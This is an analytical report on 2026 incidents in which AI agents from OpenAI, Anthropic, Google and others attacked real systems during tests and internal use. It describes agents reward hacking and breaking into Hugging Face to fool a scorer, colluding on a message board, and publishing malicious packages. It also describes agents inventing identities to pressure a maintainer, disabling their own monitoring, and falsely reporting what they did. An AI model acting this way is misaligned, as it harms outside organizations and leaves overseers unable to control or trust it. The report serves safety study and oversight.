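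METR and Redwood Research published odder findings on the same day. According to Greenblatt, the agents had worked out within four hours how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could already get the right flag for any task. But they had also read the research paper that introduced the test, and concluded that the scorer would check how they had got the flag. Most of them went to Hugging Face to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

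The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include that check, so they could have submitted their flags and received full marks. If they hadn't read the paper, they might have cheated without breaking into Hugging Face.

The evidence for this account comes from 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined. In their written reasoning, 97 showed interest in the scorer, and 89 in solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60% of them, and solutions or records for about 30%. These numbers are rough because GPT-5.6 Sol classified the reasoning and the investigators didn't have time to check its work carefully. The motives also overlap, since a record of a successful attempt could reveal both a solution and how the scorer had judged it.

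Even so, METR and Redwood's version is more convincing. Hugging Face had to infer a motive from what the agents did, while METR and Redwood could read what the agents wrote as they decided to join. OpenAI had those records too, and may have thought the difference unimportant because both versions describe reward hacking.

But the difference affects how to prevent such attacks. If the agents had only been looking for solutions, OpenAI could have reduced the danger by making sure no solutions were online. Agents trying to learn how a scorer works may attack any system that might hold a clue. Some had only a vague hope of finding something useful, and the agent that coordinated much of the cheating thought Hugging Face might even be running the programs it had to hack. It had no good evidence for this and soon stopped pursuing the idea.

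### How the agents justified the attack

METR and Redwood later examined the models' reasoning, which shows that many considered what they were doing to be cheating. Fortune had suggested in late July that they might not have. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one agent wrote. Another acknowledged that the attack was outside its task and then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

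A few agents held back. One recognized the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. Another asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset and request access. A third vetoed the plan because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the second agent obeyed. So the agents could apply an ethical rule, and even enforce it on one another, during a break-in they knew was wrong. But METR and Redwood found that such scruples rarely changed what the agents did.

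No agent alerted a human. A search of about 1,300 records found between three and six in which an agent considered alerting one. Some of these agents decided that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no way to reach anyone. OpenAI could fairly easily give agents a way to report problems, but most of the agents never looked for one.

The agents cooperated, sometimes at their own expense. Many believed they had ruined their own chances because the scorer would see that they had come across a flag by improper means. Some of these agreed to experiments that could end their own runs but might give the others useful information. One with a large remaining budget hesitated, then gave in to pressure from the rest and concluded, "Sacrifice rational." METR and Redwood noticed no agents that took help while avoiding shared work.

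The agents also developed rules for working together. One agent gave out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and others claimed ownership of shared files or called for a halt. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, several began signing their messages cryptographically. The rules didn't always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan, heard nothing and went ahead.

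The investigators warned that GPT-5.6 Sol, which read most of the records for them, may have exaggerated how impressive the coordination was. The agents also spent days on elaborate projects based on a false belief about the scorer, and in the period studied they never found a general way to fool it. Many agents tried to falsify records of their own work to fool the scorer, but they rarely showed any interest in deceiving people.

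### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI blames a combination of impossible tasks, long persistence and messages between agents. The evidence for the role of impossible tasks is strong. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore nearly 50 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Some of the 198 may just be very hard, but the test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of all the tasks can't be solved in the intended way.

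The longer OpenAI let an agent work, the more likely it was to explore its sandbox and end up on the board. Training had also rewarded this kind of exploring. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it found a way to copy the original and got full credit. Another had to publish a post with a particular time on it, though the website offered no way to set the time. It gave itself administrator rights over the machine and used them to change the time. Such attempts became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model.

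OpenAI also trains its models to work in teams, using an official messaging tool. The company thinks the agents generalized from this and began improvising their own channels when the tool wasn't available. During the same training run, the overall rate of unauthorized messages stayed roughly constant, but agents increasingly used them to share information they weren't supposed to, such as data from their tasks.

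This explanation fits the evidence well, but OpenAI's description of the combination as "rare and unexpected" is harder to accept. The company had deliberately trained the model to be persistent. The test's creators had said that some tasks might be impossible. OpenAI's staff had seen the message board in May and again in June. By 7 July the only thing missing was a new way out of the sandbox, and the agents found one within hours.

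### The hundredfold drop

After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often its models attack systems outside their task while working on ExploitGym. The rate could drop more than a hundredfold when the models had the instructions and surrounding software that customers use. OpenAI attributes the drop to ChatGPT's setup in one part of its report and to Codex's setup in another, where it calls the experiments preliminary.

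It's a large effect, and it makes a similar attack by an ordinary ChatGPT user's agent seem much less likely. But OpenAI published the ratio without the underlying rates, and "can drop" may describe the best result rather than the typical one. Even a hundredth of a high rate may be too much when a company runs tens of thousands of agents. A hundredth of the 1,200 agents on the board would be 12, and a group that small would have found it much harder to work on the scale seen in July. But a single agent found both the leaked credentials and the first way into Hugging Face.

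The result also doesn't show which part of the setup helped. Clear instructions alone can't explain the improvement, because ExploitGym's instructions told the agents to use only one flaw, and the agents spent days trying to get around that rule. The result doesn't show that the models themselves had become safer either. Their weights were the same in both setups, so a researcher who runs a model without the usual instructions could still get the original behaviour.

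The finding suggests that OpenAI could have run a safer test in July, because an agent told to leave other people's systems alone can still show how well it hacks the program it was assigned.

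## Tests that reached real companies by mistake

OpenAI's models had to break out of a sandbox before they could attack Hugging Face. In four other tests, Claude models got into real organizations' systems without breaking out, because the testers had unknowingly left an internet connection open.

The testing firm Irregular had built all four as capture-the-flag exercises, which work much like ExploitGym. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but did not tell them which systems they could attack. A model that came across a real website therefore had some reason to think the site was part of the exercise.

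Anthropic began looking for such cases on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. It stopped all its hacking tests that day and searched 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. On 27 July the company contacted the three organizations involved. It reached two, and neither had noticed an intrusion.

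The search missed a case. In August, while collecting records for METR to examine, staff found more runs with internet access, including one from January in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into an outsider's machine. The victim can't have heard about it until about seven months later. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records from all kinds of tests and training. A first scan picked out the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. Claude read those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

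That is fairly reassuring, though Claude can miss things. Another Claude-based monitor that Anthropic tried flagged only about 1% of the actions in the incident that worried the company most. The monitor flagged about half of the actions when researchers hid the attacking model's reasoning from it.

### How three exercises went wrong

For one exercise, Irregular made up a target company, but a real company had the same name. Claude Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 actions attacking the practice system without finding the flag, then came across the real company's web application and attacked that. It downloaded the users' email addresses, read chat histories and deleted a user account. The same mistake occurred with the same company in four separate runs. The model also found accounts there that earlier intruders seemed to have left behind, and Anthropic suspects they were other AI agents.

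An internal research model, about as capable as Claude Mythos 5, lost its target when the practice machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model searched for the machine, found the internet, and spent a long time testing whether the internet was real before concluding that it was a sealed replica. It scanned about 9,000 targets and mistook some nearby machines for other contestants' practice systems. It then broke into one company's application, downloaded files and left a program for controlling the system remotely. It stopped when it recognized that the company was real.

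The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target. It tried to give up, but a mistake in Anthropic's test software made the command for ending the task fail. It tried seven more times during the run. It also gained administrator access to an outsider's machine, changed the settings to make access easier, and read one person's private information. The run ended when the model used up its budget. Anthropic is less worried about this case than about the others, which seems right, since a working exit command would probably have prevented it.

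### The package that went online for an hour

Opus 4.7 did the most damage, but Mythos 5's behaviour worries Anthropic more. In its exercise, Mythos 5 read that someone at the fictional company regularly installed a Python package. It decided to publish a malicious package for that person to install. By then it had reached the real internet, so the package would go on the real PyPI.

Mythos 5 settled on the plan within its first 70 actions but managed to publish the package only after about 1,400, out of nearly 1,900 in all. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account and a phone number to get the email address, so it tried payment credentials and searched for cryptocurrency to pay for a number. When that failed, it found another email service, opened an account and published three versions of the package. Anthropic thinks a human contestant who had to do all this would probably have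 realized that it was no longer an exercise.

PyPI removed the package in less than an hour. (Anthropic at one point said 90 minutes and later corrected it.) Fifteen outside systems installed it before then, and Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies, which install new packages in sandboxes to check them for malware. One company's scanner leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to get into the company's live database. The model was preparing another malicious package when its time ran out.

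The harm stayed small mostly because ordinary developers had no reason to download the package, whose name matched no existing project. A model that tampered with a popular package, as the LiteLLM attackers did in March, could reach thousands of developers in the same hour.

Mythos 5 had considered early on that all this might be real, writing that publishing to the real PyPI would be an attack and "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution." It then convinced itself that the environment was staged, because it didn't recognize the organizations that had issued the websites' security certificates and because the date was 2026. A model's training data ends months before anyone uses the model, so the real date can look made up to it. When the scanners began installing its package, it took them for scripted characters.

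### How Anthropic changed its judgement

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that connects a model to its test.) The company had told the models to attack and had wrongly told them they had no internet access, so treating what they found as simulated was arguably reasonable. Anthropic also saw a hopeful sign in the research model, the newest of the three, because it had stopped by itself.

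By September, Anthropic had found two faults in the models. One was biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. The other was recklessness, a willingness to continue a task even when this could do harm. The company said its July claims about what Claude believed had been too strong, because it had based them only on what Claude wrote.

A simple comparison supports the charge of bias. Researchers showed each result that Mythos 5 had received from its tools, on its own, to a fresh copy of the model and asked whether it came from a real or simulated system. The fresh copies judged 79% of the results to be real. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognized only three results, about 1%, as real. It had described 72% as part of a simulation and hadn't addressed the question for the other 27%. The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because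 nobody had asked Mythos 5 the question during the incident. For the research model, which had at least investigated the matter, fresh copies judged 66% of the results to be real, and the model had clearly recognized 31% as real during the incident.

### Rerunning the incidents with the evidence changed

Anthropic used a method called resampling to find out what would have stopped the models. The researchers cut the record of an incident at a chosen point, changed something the model had just read, and let it continue from there many times. If the model stopped more often, the change mattered to its decision; otherwise, its stated reason for carrying on probably wasn't the real one.

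The researchers reran Mythos 5 from just before it committed to the PyPI plan, adding strong hints that the internet was real. It acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from about 11% without the hints, but it still went ahead roughly 45% of the time, about as often as before. This is the most damning result in the assessment, because Mythos 5's whole justification was that nothing it touched was real.

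When the researchers inserted a blunter message saying that the machine was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never went ahead by the original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder to touch only the systems named in its task also helped, but the effect faded quickly. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns after reading it.

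Opus 4.7 had a different problem. It identified the company as real 89% of the time when researchers asked, but it acted as though it had permission. It raised the question of permission unprompted in only 1.5% of reruns. With further evidence that the company was real, it still acted against the site in 67% of reruns, compared with 69% without it. When the researchers added a notice from the site forbidding access, the rate fell to 23%, and the model mostly just read pages or data. A firm note from the operator brought the rate to zero.

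The results for the research model undo much of the good news from July. Anthropic reran the model from the point where it had recognized a real company and stopped, letting it take up to ten more actions. It stopped in only 5.5% of reruns. If the chance of stopping had stayed the same for every further ten actions, the model would have had an even chance of continuing for about 120 more. Anthropic thinks it might have continued indefinitely.

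The research model did give up when the researchers told it, in one experiment, that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. It stopped every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

These experiments are limited because each rerun starts partway through a record of the model's earlier actions, which may make it more likely to carry on, and because other AI models did most of the grading. METR was still investigating the incidents in early October, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Even so, the September judgement is much better supported than the July one. The open connection explains how the models reached real companies, but not why Mythos 5 continued despite strong hints, or why Opus 4.7 deleted an account on a site it had recognised as real.

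Anthropic found no single cause in its training, but it admitted one mistake. It had created a few deliberately impossible training tasks, in which a model earned a reward only by accepting failure. It left these out of the final version of Mythos 5, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy, and staff found the version without them more usable. Researchers later took a half-trained copy of Mythos 5 and continued its training with a wider set of such tasks. On a scale from 1 (best) to 10, that copy averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5. Anthropic no longer thinks the tasks made models much lazier.

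### What the models do in a simulated version

Anthropic also built simulated hacking exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems. It counted a run as severely harmful if the model, for example, faked an identity, planted malicious software, deceived a person or broke into an outsider's system. It used a second set of tasks, drawn from ordinary programming and data work, to test whether the models would try to escape a sandbox.

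| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox in other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 was the worst in the hacking exercise. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5, but no better than Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company in four runs. The newer models therefore seem to have returned to the usual level rather than improved on it. They do appear to have improved in the sandbox test.

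None of the eight models attacked a simulated Hugging Face in a simplified version of the July break-in, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to reward hack attacked it in 38% of runs. This fits OpenAI's finding that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around the rules.

The percentages are poor estimates of how often these models would attack real companies. The AI model running the simulation was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and Anthropic doesn't know how often a model faces an impossible task in ordinary work. A bigger problem is that in every severely harmful run, the model correctly judged that something about the situation was fake. Some of the messages supposedly from people had been written by a language model and read that way.

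Mythos 5 couldn't always tell the real world from a simulation. A model that could would be fairly safe if it did harm only in simulations. A simulated test can't measure how often a model mistakes the real world for a simulation, because nothing in the test is real. Much of the models' training is also simulated, and Anthropic suspects that this biases them towards thinking they are in a simulation when they are unsure.

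### Irregular and its other customers

Irregular is a Tel Aviv company, formerly called Pattern Labs, whose clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence*. The company typically puts a new model through thousands of simulations in two or three days.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the incidents to a single exercise, in which a dishonest employee uses a model to get at a company's data. Staff had checked that the company's made-up name was not already in use, but missed a little-known website that used it. The incidents were hard to spot because they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps.

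This explains the Opus 4.7 incident, but Anthropic's other incidents happened in different exercises and didn't depend on the name. The common factor was the open internet connection. Irregular says the access was unintentional, though it also argues that realistic tests sometimes need the internet because real attackers use it. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) cites a source who said the labs and Irregular hadn't fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Each side may have been relying on the other to set up the connection correctly.

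Irregular also thinks the incident reveals nothing notable about any particular model, because the real site's security was so weak that most leading models could easily break in. That's a fair point about the models' abilities, but their willingness to continue varied a great deal in Anthropic's reruns.

Other labs soon reported the same problem. On 4 August OpenAI disclosed that a misconfiguration by Irregular had let OpenAI's agents go online too, according to Cai and Satter's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026). The next day, Meta said that one of its models had exploited a flaw in another company's service. Irregular called this the "exact same evaluation-environment issue", according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). The Information, a technology news site, identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reported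 that it had altered the victim's internal systems. Meta wouldn't give more details about what the model did, according to an NPR report carried by WUWM (2026).

Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a security test in May. It guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from public code repositories in the other two. Irregular told Google at the end of July, but Google disclosed the incidents only in September, when The Wall Street Journal asked about them, according to Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026). Google said it had not needed to disclose them because they did no harm, and compared the episode to a bug bounty program. The comparison is poor because bug bounty programs invite people to look for flaws, and nobody has suggested that the companies had invited Gemini to do so.

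According to Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*, Google also said that Gemini stopped each time it realized a company was real, and that this wasn't misalignment. But Anthropic drew a similar conclusion in July about a model that usually carried on in reruns. Three stops are better evidence than one, but a model that carries on a third of the time would still have about a 30% chance of stopping in all three cases. Google would need to rerun its own incidents to know whether Gemini stops reliably.

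METR (2026) reported on 31 August that an initial scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.

In a milder case, the American startup Frontier Security was testing Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 when the model found that it could reach GitHub. It downloaded the test's official files and searched them for the answers, but did not attack anything. *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Frontier blamed a leak in the sandbox, which it had built with free software from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The institute replied that users are responsible for configuring the software. Frontier's chief executive also suggested that Kimi lacked the internal guardrails of other models, but Claude models with safety training had done much worse when they found an open connection.

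### A British test with the internet left on

AISI had connected one of its hacking tests to the internet so that the models could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. On 28 July 2026 its security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. They found that an agent had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project, and they stopped all the runs within about an hour.

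AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one challenge by seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorized actions aimed at real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it left behind. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

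The editing weakens Anthropic's reassurance that Claude never tried to hide what it did, which covers only the company's own four incidents.

AISI's instructions contributed to this. In some runs, faulty instructions made the challenge appear impossible to solve within the rules, and nobody had told the agent to leave real people alone. But the agent behaved the same way in other runs, where it had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge properly.

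### Would GPT-6 Astra do the same?

AISI then built a test for this kind of behaviour. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) put the model through simulated hacking exercises in which the internet seemed to be available by accident. They measured how often it attacked open-source projects unrelated to the exercise.

An AI model wrote 100 scenarios. Other models, mainly Claude Opus 5, simulated the network and the people on it, so nothing touched a real system. Each run began with a long summary of failed attempts, as if Astra had already been working for hours, and lasted up to 200 turns. The researchers ran each scenario five times, with OpenAI's hacking filters off.

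Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for the older GPT-5.5, which the researchers tested on fewer scenarios. Some runs ended while the model was still trying to open an account, so the rates might have been higher with more time. At its worst, Astra made harmless contributions before malicious ones and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

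In the ten scenarios that had gone worst in early testing, Astra reached this most serious stage in 26 of 50 runs (52%). When the researchers added one sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, the number fell to 4 of 49 (8%). Anthropic's exercises had no such instruction. A rate of 8% would still be far too high for a lab that runs thousands of these exercises, even if most are less tempting than these ten.

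In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked the operator for permission at least once in 82% of runs, which the two earlier models never did. No operator was there, and a standard automatic reply told it to proceed using its best judgement. Astra took this as permission in 44% of runs. A person might well do the same, but Astra sometimes noted that the reply was automated and went ahead anyway. Testers could easily fix their side of the problem by pausing the run until a human answers.

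The study has the same weakness as Anthropic's simulations. Astra often suspected that its surroundings were fake. Sometimes it was right, as when it spotted a bug in a simulated CAPTCHA, but it once wrongly dismissed a string as fake because it counted 63 characters instead of the usual 64. It also attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real.

Souly and colleagues can't tell how much of the rise from 6% to 29% came from Astra being quicker to suspect a simulation. They point out that Astra broke the rules of the exercise whether or not the targets were real. In ordinary use, OpenAI's filters would probably have blocked much of this behaviour.

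## AI agents at work inside the labs

Better isolation would have prevented most of the break-ins during tests, but it would do much less to limit the agents that lab staff use every day, because those agents need access to do their work. An agent that repairs a training program has to be able to change the program, and one that runs experiments needs a credential for the training cluster.

### What the agents do and what they can reach

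AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs and is taking over parts of the research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents working alone succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded much more often at monitoring a training run (79%) than at launching one (35%). At customer prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day, and the top tenth used at least $23,000.

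Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable unreleased model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. The figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and people tend to be poor judges of their own productivity. Even if the model made them only four times as productive, three quarters of their output would depend on it.

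Delaney and colleagues list what a lab's internal models and their users can often access: the training machines, the tests used to decide whether a model is safe, the weights, the security controls and the private code. A dishonest employee with that access would worry any security team. A fault in a model can spread further than one employee's dishonesty because every copy has it, and a lab may run thousands of copies at once. An outsider can also take over an agent with a piece of text. However, a lab can record everything an agent does, including its written reasoning, which no employer can do with a person.

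In the spring of 2026, METR placed researcher David Rein inside Anthropic to look for weaknesses that a misbehaving model could exploit. He found overly broad permissions, some unmonitored jobs, and monitors that were easy to fool, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026). He also found the models "comically bad" at key steps, so they couldn't yet do meaningful damage. But their incompetence is a poor safeguard, because if Anthropic's agents have improved about as much as OpenAI's, they now succeed at long tasks at least twice as often as when he tested them.

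### How a fault could reach the next model

An agent can change the next model without editing the weights directly, by altering the training code, the practice tasks, the examples that models write for one another, or the programs that grade answers.

Grading seems the most likely route, because it can go wrong without anyone intending harm. Suppose a reinforcement learning task has no honest solution and the model cheats in one attempt out of 100. If the grader misses the cheating, only that attempt earns a reward, so everything the model learns from the task pushes it towards cheating.

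OpenAI has published a case in which an agent took data from a government website without permission, and the AI model grading its work failed to flag this consistently, marking some of the responses wrong and others right (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). In another case, on 6 October, the grader itself tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found in an evaluation. Neither case is known to have changed a finished model.

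Ordinary record-keeping by agents could do similar damage. Anthropic has described case studies in which agents altered records, hid a change to some code or mislabelled a transcript. One wrong label does little harm, but if a lab uses thousands of labels from agents to teach a model what good behaviour looks like, the model can learn any consistent error in them.

An attacker could use the same routes on purpose. The flaw in Cline's bug-sorting agent showed how an outsider could use text to get a product's publishing credentials. At a lab, a hijacked agent might hold credentials for the training code. A dishonest employee could also tell an agent to change that code, possibly using an internal version of the model without safety training. Having a second person review every change gets harder as agents write more code than people have time to read, and a lab may be tempted to let other agents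 review it.

There is no publicly known case of a hijacked agent corrupting a lab's next model. Faults in grading, which can occur without an attacker, are better documented.

### OpenAI's 19 cases

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. The cases dated from January to 6 October, but most were from May or June, and OpenAI found or disclosed those only months later. The company began publishing the cases in September under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*).

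The last four cases published by that date all happened in June, and OpenAI rated two of them critical. One was the case with the faulty grader. An internal model, which OpenAI described as highly persistent, was looking for data on hospital beds for a research task. When the government website refused its request, the model got past the access controls and downloaded 24 years of data. The question of whether this was ethical came up several times in its written reasoning.

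In the other critical case, a model looking up public data got into an organization's internal system. It changed the system and kept its access after someone undid the changes. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* (2026) adds that the model downloaded 147,451 rows from private tables and didn't tell its graders what it had done.

On 26 June a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't given it and used the money to complete a task. It reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned" and that anyone could have stolen them, since the details were public. OpenAI discovered the payment in September, at least 67 days later. It was also slow to find two of the other three cases.

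The fourth case is less dramatic but harder to explain. An agent knew it wasn't allowed to use the web, but used outside services to do what its environment blocked. It kept developing this method after it had found another way to answer the question, and even after it had finished the task.

People who monitor these agents often say the agents are too determined to finish their tasks. In a discussion of *How we monitor internal coding agents*, one person involved in the monitoring said the main kind of misalignment they saw was an obsession with completing the task, or seeming to complete it. This fits the wallet and hospital data cases well, but not the case of an agent that carries on when nothing remains to complete. Training may have rewarded that agent so often for getting around restrictions that it came to do so without a reason, but one case is not enough to settle that.

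An OpenAI agent also breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the Australian government didn't learn of it until September. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but the incident as "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The delay probably did more political damage than the intrusion. For about three months, the portal's operators had no chance to check what the agent had reached or to close the gap before a more dangerous intruder found it.

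### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

OpenAI found its next problem much sooner. On 20 October it disclosed that two agents doing routine coding work, one repairing a testing system and the other moving a program, had treated ordinary instructions as permission to weaken the company's monitoring for misbehaviour. The first case dates from 3 October, and OpenAI discovered the second on 6 October, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reported that the company didn't count either case among its most severe incidents.

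Both agents had considered whether they should leave the safeguards alone. Afterwards, the second falsely told its user that it had not removed the monitor. It may have been lying or may have summarized a long job badly. Either way, the user couldn't find out what the agent had done just by asking it, and would have had to check.

OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation yet. It thinks the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning the agents were overzealous in following instructions, but it is also testing the more worrying possibility that its models tend to avoid monitoring and look for excuses to do so. CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* reports that the company had also seen several cases of agents launching software with the monitoring off. These cases make coincidence less likely, though a model that has learned to strip a program down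 to what the task requires might do all of this without trying to avoid monitoring.

### Claude on real websites

On 9 October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

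The best-known case happened in July, when Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police system marked it as spam, so detectives lost little or no time, although a more believable tip might have sent them after an innocent person. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Fortune and The Business Times covered the case in October.

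Haiku is Anthropic's line of small, cheap models, so this kind of harm doesn't require anything like the hacking ability of Mythos 5. It is also hard to catch with security tools. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that, some time before the October report, the company had introduced an automatic check that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test or use an internet connection it shouldn't have. But when a model has permission to browse, filling in a form on a public website looks much like its assigned work. A monitor has to detect that the form's contents are false and that a real police force will receive them.

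### How often agents cheat

Lists of incidents don't show how often incidents happen, because nobody knows how many runs passed without one. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched a public *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

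The spread suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce cheating. But 25 scenarios cover only a small part of what agents do, and rates like these depend heavily on the test. GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model in the same line as Gray Swan's best performer, tried to attack outside projects in 29% of AISI's simulated exercises. In AISI's other tests, Claude Mythos Preview tried to cheat 7.8% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 12.6%, according to *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. The tracker's top performers are also commercial products, and a lab's own staff may be using newer models that outsiders have never tested.

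Testing agents one at a time misses cheating that spreads between them. In November 2026 the researcher Sumer Vaid published *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, based on 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Vaid registered the experiments in advance, which makes it harder to report only the striking results. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, and agents kept cheating on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

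Together, the two sets of results make a low individual rate of cheating look less reassuring. If each of 256 agents has a 0.8% chance of cheating on its own, there is about an 87% chance that at least one will, and the others may then copy it. This assumes that the agents decide independently at first and that Gray Swan's rate applies to the job in question, neither of which is certain. Vaid's agents were also in experiments, where an example of cheating may be easier to notice than in a busy company. But OpenAI's agents seem to have influenced one another in much the same way on their message board in July.

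A lab could reduce the danger by keeping agents apart unless a task requires them to work together. It could also test teams of agents before using them, since a model's score when tested alone is weak evidence of what it will do in a group.

### Risk before a model is released

A company may use a model internally for some time before the public can use it, which is when public debate about it usually begins. Delaney and colleagues note that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its launch and that Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before announcing it. During this period, the model is often more capable than anything on the market, and few outsiders can examine it. A company may never release a model if it decides that the model speeds up its research too much to share with competitors.

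They recommend that a lab write a risk report whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and that the report argue why this is safe. The report would cover the model's means, motive and opportunity. Means are what the model can do. Evidence about motive includes past reward hacking and how the model behaves when researchers give it a tempting chance to misbehave. Opportunity depends on the model's permissions and on how well the lab monitors it. The lab would give regulators the details of its defences against dishonest staff in confidence, since publishing them could help those staff.

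In July, shortly before it announced the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI gave an example of why this stage matters. One of its internal models, which had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture, kept trying to escape its sandbox and get around its restrictions. *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, also by Mowshowitz, praises the company for pausing the model's internal use while it built new safeguards, but complains that people now expect models to be misaligned and act only when the misalignment gets in the way. Both reactions seem fair, because pausing the model was right, but adding barriers doesn't fix what makes it push against them.

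METR used the same three headings in its spring assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It assessed each company as a whole instead of waiting for a product launch, which let it examine the companies' best internal models and those models' written reasoning. METR disclosed the concessions it made to get this access. Any company could have withdrawn without the public finding out, and METR left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly support and didn't consider central.

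In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that the expected harm from its models' known misalignment is low and that severe, widespread misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely. The reasons it gives for doubting this include the possibility that the models are better at acting covertly, or recognize tests more often, than it believes. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered a different part of the report, on AI speeding up AI research. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

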